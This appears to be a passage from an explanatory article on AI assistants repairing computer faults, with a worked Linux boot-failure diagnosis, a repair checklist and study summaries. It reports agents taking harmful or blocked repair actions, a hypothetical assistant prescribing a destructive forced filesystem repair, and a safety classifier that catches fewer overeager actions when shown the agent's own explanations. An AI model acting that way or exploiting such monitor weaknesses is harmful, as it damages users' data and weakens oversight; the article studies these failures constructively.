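| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 49.1% | 1.7% | 0.014 | 92.1% |

ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools. RAG collects current measurements and makes one plan each time it runs. Keep-agent groups alerts by fixed rules, then prompts the model for a diagnosis and a repair plan.

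RAG with Kimi K2.5 took more than 98% of its actions on services that the incident could have affected, and all its actions were permitted. Yet it repaired nothing, and users experienced about 50% more disruption than when nobody intervened. ReAct with the same model had a much higher risk score but less disruption. Each result averages only three runs, one per application, so chance may explain some of the differences. Even so, a low risk score doesn't show that an agent's repairs are helping.

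A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a timely repair either. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but made two useless changes to its settings and proposed a third change that the safety rules blocked. By the time it chose the right repair, rolling back to the previous version, the fault had only two minutes left and the repair came too late.

A safeguard that checks the diagnosis would need the evidence for it, but Anthropic's classifier became worse at catching overeager actions when Anthropic gave it the agent's explanations and command output. Anthropic suspects that the longer text was harder to read and that the agent's account influenced the verdict. A safeguard can avoid relying on that account by inspecting the machine itself, as StateWise does for individual stored facts. Choosing between a missing driver and a damaged log is harder, because the safeguard must first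 identify which observation would distinguish them.

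## What to check before a risky repair

A wrong repair usually causes lasting loss because nobody tested the diagnosis and nobody limited the damage in advance. The following steps deal with both problems:

1. Stop writing to the affected disk. Installing recovery software on it, for example, can overwrite the deleted files the owner hopes to recover.
2. Save the logs and the exact error text before restarting, because a restart can erase the only record of an intermittent fault.
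3. Find the disk passphrase or recovery key, and make a recovery medium. The repair may trigger a request for the key, and a laptop that won't start can't make its own USB stick.
4. Copy whatever the owner can't replace to another device, then open some of the copied files there. Until someone opens them, nobody knows whether the copy works.
5. Run read-only checks to narrow down the causes.
6. Name at least two causes and the test that separates them. An adviser who has only one cause in mind tends to fit every new fact to it.
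7. Confirm the target by its size, serial number or identifier, since the right command can destroy the wrong partition.
8. Simulate the repair if the tool allows it. The owner can still back out of an unexpected deletion at this point.
9. Make the smallest change that could fix the fault, one change at a time. It is easier to undo, and the owner will know which change worked.
10. Check the result before the next step, because later commands may depend on a change that never happened.

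The order of the checks can change with the evidence. If the saved log shows read errors, the owner should copy the drive before checking anything else. A copy of the `ddrescue` manual on manpagez warns that each time a physically damaged drive starts up and returns data may be the last. Starting an older kernel writes to the disk, so the owner should read the log before trying it.

Checking that the copied files open matters more than checking that the copy can start a computer. Veeam's *Restored Linux Machine Fails to Boot* covers restored systems that won't start because the boot image is faulty or a settings file lists the old disk's identifier. In either case, the owner's photographs could still be intact.

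Naming a second possible cause helps because boot errors often sound more definite than they are. In Launchpad's bug report *booting drops to initramfs shell*, an Ubuntu 8.10 machine timed out waiting for its main disk, but started normally when the owner typed `exit`. The disk had probably been slow to appear. According to Red Hat's *Kernel panic on boot following "dracut Warning*, a missing main volume can result from a wrong filter, a wrong path in the bootloader's settings or a missing component in the boot image. The fix ends with rebuilding the boot image, but rebuilding it before correcting a wrong filter or path would leave the fault in place.

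A command run on the wrong disk or partition can produce errors that look like damage. In *Linux Boot Trouble*, Abramowitz describes trying to mount `/dev/sda3` on a laptop with Windows and Linux. The error message included "bad superblock", which sounds like filesystem damage, but a further check suggested that it was the wrong partition. The laptop later started when Abramowitz chose Ubuntu from the firmware's boot menu. Device names can change between restarts, so the owner should confirm the target again after each restart.

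### The laptop, from first message to repair

Suppose the laptop runs Fedora on an XFS filesystem. The owner types `Failed to mount /sysroot` into a chat assistant and asks for a fix. A good first reply doesn't propose a repair. It asks the owner to leave the laptop on, photograph the whole screen and answer three questions:

- Does the laptop contain files that exist nowhere else?
- Does it normally ask for a disk passphrase before the login screen?
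- Did the update finish, and has anything else changed since the last successful start, such as a new drive?

The answers determine whether to copy files first, whether the disk needs unlocking, and whether to suspect something other than the update. The owner replies that two years of photographs exist only on the laptop, that it never asks for a passphrase, and that the update seemed to finish. The photograph shows this (all the output in this example is invented):

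```
[FAILED] Failed to mount sysroot.mount - /sysroot.
See 'systemctl status sysroot.mount' for details.
[DEPEND] Dependency failed for initrd-root-fs.target
Generating "/run/initramfs/rdsosreport.txt"
Entering emergency mode. Exit the shell to continue.
```

The laptop has stopped at an emergency prompt inside the boot image, where the owner can type simple commands. McKee, Louzao and Sträter, in *How to debug Dracut problems*, list the kernel's settings, the partition identifiers and the boot log among the things to collect there. The assistant requests four read-only commands and a photograph of the results:

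```
# cat /proc/cmdline
BOOT_IMAGE=(hd0,gpt2)/vmlinuz-7.0.12-200.fc44.x86_64
root=UUID=5c1e7d42-9b0a-4f36-8e21-d3a6f0b97c58 ro rhgb quiet
# blkid
/dev/nvme0n1p1: UUID="7A3C-19E4" TYPE="vfat"
/dev/nvme0n1p2: UUID="b0f2c6aa-41d7-4c0e-9a55-2e8d13f7706b" TYPE="ext4"
/dev/nvme0n1p3: UUID="5c1e7d42-9b0a-4f36-8e21-d3a6f0b97c58" TYPE="xfs"
# journalctl -b -u sysroot.mount -o cat
Mounting sysroot.mount - /sysroot...
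mount: /sysroot: unknown filesystem type 'xfs'.
Failed to mount sysroot.mount - /sysroot.
# dmesg | grep -iE 'nvme|i/o error'
nvme nvme0: pci function 0000:01:00.0
 nvme0n1: p1 p2 p3
```

The identifier after `root=` matches the third partition, which rules out a wrong identifier. "Unknown filesystem type" suggests that the kernel had no usable XFS driver. If so, the kernel never examined the filesystem, and the failed mount isn't evidence of damage. The filesystem could still be damaged. The log contains no read errors, but the kernel has read very little of the drive.

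The test that separates a missing driver from a damaged filesystem is to mount the partition from a system that has the driver. A recovery USB stick makes this possible and also lets the owner copy the photographs. The owner makes a Fedora stick on a borrowed computer, starts the laptop from it and plugs in an external drive:

```
$ lsblk -o NAME,SIZE,MODEL,SERIAL,FSTYPE
NAME          SIZE MODEL            SERIAL     FSTYPE
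sda          57.8G USB Flash Drive  0F2211A7   iso9660
sdb         931.5G Portable SSD     PX84K2210
└─sdb1      931.5G                             exfat
nvme0n1     476.9G NVMe 512GB       N5H20417
├─nvme0n1p1   600M                             vfat
├─nvme0n1p2     1G                             ext4
└─nvme0n1p3 475.3G                             xfs
$ sudo smartctl -a /dev/nvme0 | grep -E 'overall|Used|Integrity'
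SMART overall-health self-assessment test result: PASSED
Percentage Used:                    6%
Media and Data Integrity Errors:    0
$ sudo mount -o ro,norecovery /dev/nvme0n1p3 /mnt
```

The size, model and filesystem type show which partition belongs to the laptop, and that partition mounts without an error. The owner copies the photographs to the external drive and opens several on the borrowed computer. After the owner unmounts the partition, `xfs_repair -n` finds nothing wrong, so filesystem damage is now very unlikely.

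The assistant then has the owner look for the XFS driver, `xfs.ko`, in the boot images of the last two kernels:

```
$ sudo mount -o ro,noload /dev/nvme0n1p2 /mnt
$ sudo lsinitrd /mnt/initramfs-7.0.11-200.fc44.x86_64.img | grep -c xfs.ko
1
$ sudo lsinitrd /mnt/initramfs-7.0.12-200.fc44.x86_64.img | grep -c xfs.ko
0
```

The older image contains the driver that the new one lacks. If the missing driver is the fault, the older kernel should start. It does, so the owner now has a working system with a web browser and can make the repair there.

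One more check comes first. `dracut` copies drivers into the image from `/lib/modules`. If the new kernel's XFS driver were missing there too, a rebuilt image would have the same fault, and the owner would need to reinstall the kernel's packages. In this case the driver is there. The owner can try out the repair by building an image under a temporary name:

```
$ sudo dracut /var/tmp/test.img 7.0.12-200.fc44.x86_64
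$ sudo lsinitrd /var/tmp/test.img | grep -c xfs.ko
1
$ sudo cp /boot/initramfs-7.0.12-200.fc44.x86_64.img ~/old.img
$ sudo cp /var/tmp/test.img /boot/initramfs-7.0.12-200.fc44.x86_64.img
```

Only the last command changes a file that the laptop needs in order to start. The owner restarts the laptop, selects the new kernel and confirms with `uname -r` that it is running. They also search the kernel's log for read errors, since a laptop might start even if its drive is failing.

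| Suspected cause | Deciding evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifier | The bootloader's setting matches the partition | Ruled out at the emergency prompt |
| Filesystem damage | The partition mounts and `xfs_repair -n` finds no errors | Very unlikely once the recovery stick is running |
| Failing drive | No read errors, a good health report and a successful copy | Unlikely, but never fully ruled out |
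| Faulty boot image | The new image lacks the driver, and a rebuilt one works | Confirmed by the repair |

All this might take an afternoon, most of it spent making the stick and copying photographs. An owner with a tested backup could go from the emergency prompt straight to the older kernel and finish in perhaps 20 minutes.

### The answer that skips to a forced repair

A worse assistant might answer the first message with "Your filesystem is corrupted. Boot from a USB stick and run `xfs_repair -L /dev/nvme0n1p3`." The reply is short, names a real tool and would look competent to most owners.

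| | Checks first | Forced repair |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | The full screen, the boot log and both boot images | One error line |
| Diagnosis | Missing driver | Filesystem damage |
| Photographs during the repair | Copied and opened elsewhere | Only on the disk under repair |
| What changes | One boot file, with the old version saved | The XFS log and any records the program "corrects" |
| Result | The new kernel starts | The same error returns |

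On this laptop, the forced repair would probably do little direct harm, because an orderly shutdown leaves no unfinished changes in the XFS log. If the owner had held down the power button during the update, the repair could discard recent changes. The repair wouldn't fix the laptop in either case, and an owner who then thinks the filesystem is beyond repair may format it.

### What a responsible answer contains

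Before the owner replaces the boot image, a responsible answer might read:

> The new boot image has no XFS driver. The older image has one and the older kernel starts, so the missing driver is the likely cause, but it is not yet clear why it is missing. If the new kernel still fails with the driver in place, this diagnosis is wrong or incomplete. The next command replaces one file, `/boot/initramfs-7.0.12-200.fc44.x86_64.img`, and does not change your documents. You can undo it by starting the older kernel and copying `old.img` back. If the drive disappears or reports read errors, it's best to stop and turn the laptop off.

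This answer shows the owner that "the older kernel starts" is an observation and "the missing driver is the cause" is an inference. It also specifies a result that would count against the diagnosis. Without one, the owner may treat a second failure as a reason to repeat the repair more aggressively.

The description should name the exact file or partition the command changes, because "this repairs your boot setup" gives the owner nothing to check. The undo instructions have to work in whatever state a failed repair leaves the machine. "Copy the old file back" is useless to someone who can't start the laptop, so the answer includes how to start it with the older kernel.

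Such an answer also helps the next adviser, who may be a relative or a repair shop. In *Helping the Helper*, a language model asked older adults for missing context and rephrased their technology questions. Younger adults, who often informally help with these problems, found the rephrased questions easier to understand.

Some signs mean the owner should stop and call a data-recovery specialist, provided the files are worth the cost:

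- The drive clicks, grinds or keeps disappearing.
- The number of read errors grows during copying.
- The owner has deleted or formatted the only copy of important files.
- A RAID array won't start, and nobody knows the order of its drives.

For a failing drive, stopping means turning off the power. But if the disk is unlocked and its LUKS header has been overwritten, the owner should leave the machine running.

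### When an assistant should ask

Language models rarely ask questions, even when they can tell that something is missing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but nearly always answered them when simply prompted to answer. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, requested clarification on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given relevant background text. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask more.

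More recent work suggests that agents still struggle to decide when to ask for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave agents tasks with information left out, which they could ask a person for. With all the information supplied at the start, agents solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 64–88% of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, the best model solved 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks.

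Asking more often isn't enough. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), agents forced to ask a question each time asked more questions, but only about 6–10% of them uncovered a user's rule that mattered later. Models that chose when to ask did so less often, and 10–22% of their questions uncovered such a rule. *From Questions to Decisions* (Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) reports a similar problem with planning tasks. The four models tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't.

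A laptop owner's answers can be incomplete too. When an agent in the planning study proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the time people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. An assistant that says "tell me more about the problem" may never learn that the battery ran out during the update. The more specific question "did the laptop lose power during the update?" should get a useful answer.

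Two studies of fault diagnosis show how tracking rival causes can improve the questions a model asks. In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò (2026) tested a model on 100 solved electrical, hydraulic and mechanical problems from forums, which it diagnosed by questioning a simulated user. Another model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, with partial credit for finding the right part of the machine. The first model scored 67.3 when it answered at once and 72.3 when it asked five questions first.

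Their method scored 79.2 with an average of 5.2 questions, so the number of questions can't explain the gain. The method keeps a list of possible causes and looks for evidence against the leading one. If a water pump sometimes won't start, it might ask whether the motor is silent or hums. A hum makes a power fault less likely and a motor fault more likely. Without this challenge to the leading cause, the score fell to 74.0.

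A longer list of causes did not help by itself. A method that recorded 21 causes per case scored 61.5, below the score for answering immediately, often because it listed a good explanation but selected another. In ten cases, the researchers added a plausible but wrong guess from the user, and their method adopted the guess in two of them. The owner should therefore report what they saw and label any theory as a guess.

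The other study, *DQA* (Kapoor, Dundua and colleagues, 2026), tested Amazon's support system on 150 workplace IT problems. A standard system that searched old support cases succeeded in 41.3% of them. A version that grouped those cases by cause and tracked the evidence for each cause succeeded in 78.7%, and needed an average of 3.9 replies instead of 8.4. So good questions can shorten a conversation. However, most of the problems involved permissions and access, and few home users have a large archive of solved cases about their machine.

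Both studies relied on AI models to judge the results and on simulated users, who may answer more fully than real ones. In the forum study, the uncertainty ranges for the 72.3 and 79.2 scores overlap. The direction of the results is plausible, but an owner shouldn't expect gains of the same size.

A question is useful if different answers would lead to different next steps. One prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) applies a similar rule to factual questions, where the model should ask for clarification only if plausible readings lead to different answers. A prompt in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) allows one short question at a time and forbids asking for data that a tool can retrieve. A repair agent should therefore read the partition list itself and ask the user only about facts the software can't detect, such as a clicking noise or which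 files matter most.

### Read-only tools for assistants

Read-only tools let an assistant collect evidence without being able to run a repair. Red Hat's *Using the MCP server for RHEL to enable AI assistants* describes a server that provides such tools for the company's version of Linux. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The server is read-only by default, and an administrator has to turn on a separate mode before a model can change anything.

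The model chooses from a fixed set of tools, including `list_block_devices`, `get_journal_logs` and `read_file`, according to Stacklok's directory of MCP servers. Red Hat said at the first release that the MCP server runs only commands people have vetted in advance and gives the model no open command line. In Red Hat's setup instructions, the server connects through an ordinary account instead of root, and the administrator can limit which log files it may read.

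These limits prevent an accidental `xfs_repair -L` as long as the model has no other access to the machine, but they also make some diagnoses harder. An ordinary account usually can't read a drive's health report, and the server needs a running Linux system, so the laptop's owner would first have to boot from a recovery stick. Red Hat calls the server a developer preview, offers no support for it and advises against using it for important work.

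*Guarded Command Execution* describes an optional linux-mcp-server feature that lets the model write its own scripts. A second AI model, the gatekeeper, checks whether each script matches its description and whether scripts labelled read-only change anything. A person then approves scripts that change the system, but not ones that only read. The developers advise against requiring approval for every script because of "approval fatigue". The feature is experimental, and the page's table of scores for possible gatekeeper models contains only question marks, so readers can't tell how well any of them works.

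Red Hat demonstrates the feature on a server where users can't create files because the disk is supposedly full. The model's first check finds 9.7 gigabytes free. Its next check shows that the filesystem has used all its inodes, the records it needs for each file, because one folder contains about 12.5 million files. The administrator doesn't know whether anyone needs those files, so he asks the model to raise the limit on inodes from 30% of the disk to 35% instead of deleting anything. He approves that one command, and the model checks that inodes are now available.

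This demonstration follows much of the sequence, including a small change and a check of the result. But the company was demonstrating its own product on a single fault, and the administrator made the important decision not to delete anything. Clark and colleagues' tests showed that read-only access doesn't guarantee a good choice of checks.

### The cost of questions, delay and refusal

Answering a few questions before a repair may not tire people who just want a working computer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found little sign that questions were tiring in an experiment with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Half answered two short questions before seeing the AI's recommendation. They were slightly more satisfied than the others, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort.

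In the experiment, two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged and spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 39% and 81 seconds in the other group. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations, so part of the effect may be that the recommendations suited them better.

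Repairs may be different, because the owner has more at stake and the errors are harder to spot. But an owner who has just answered three questions about their disk may still assume the assistant has the right partition. The assistant should therefore ask them to compare the target partition with the `lsblk` output immediately before any command that writes to the disk.

Another objection is that a stranded owner who gets questions instead of a command may follow a worse forum post. For example, Windows OS Hub suggests `fsck /dev/sda1 -y`, which automatically answers yes to every repair, for boot failures that call for a manual disk check. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 991 Reddit questions about phones, computers and data recovery for *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, and found misleading and potentially unsafe suggestions among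 the replies.

When Rahman and colleagues gave the questions to six AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, the models also often recommended unsafe recovery steps before securing the data. The prompts called for concise, practical answers, which may have discouraged the models from asking questions, and an AI model scored the answers. The results suggest that a quick command from an assistant isn't necessarily safer than the forum post it replaces, but they don't show whether owners would do better with the forum or the assistant.

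Refusing to help can do harm too. The owner still has a broken laptop, may not be able to afford a repair shop, and may need a document by morning. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, reproduces OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions. Under that rule, the assistant should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do, which may include actions that are hard to reverse, against the burden of asking. The assistant should normally attempt an answer, and can state a minor assumption for the user to correct.

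The same reasoning applies to repairs. As in the earlier rule for checks and copies, the amount of checking should depend on what the owner could lose:

| What a wrong repair could cost | Example | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | Restarting a printing service | State any assumption and go ahead |
| A working system, with the files safe elsewhere | Rebuilding a boot image | Find the cause, confirm the target, save the old file and have a way to start the machine |
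| The only copy of files or a key | Erasing a filesystem's log, formatting a partition or clearing the TPM | Follow the whole sequence |
| More data each minute the drive runs | Any repair on a clicking drive | Turn it off and call a specialist |

An owner who needs a document tonight and has no second computer or spare drive can't follow the whole sequence, but they can still photograph the screen and run the four commands at the emergency prompt. If the results show no read errors or corruption, starting the older kernel is a reasonable risk. If that kernel starts, they should upload the document and their most important photos to online storage before trying to fix the new one.
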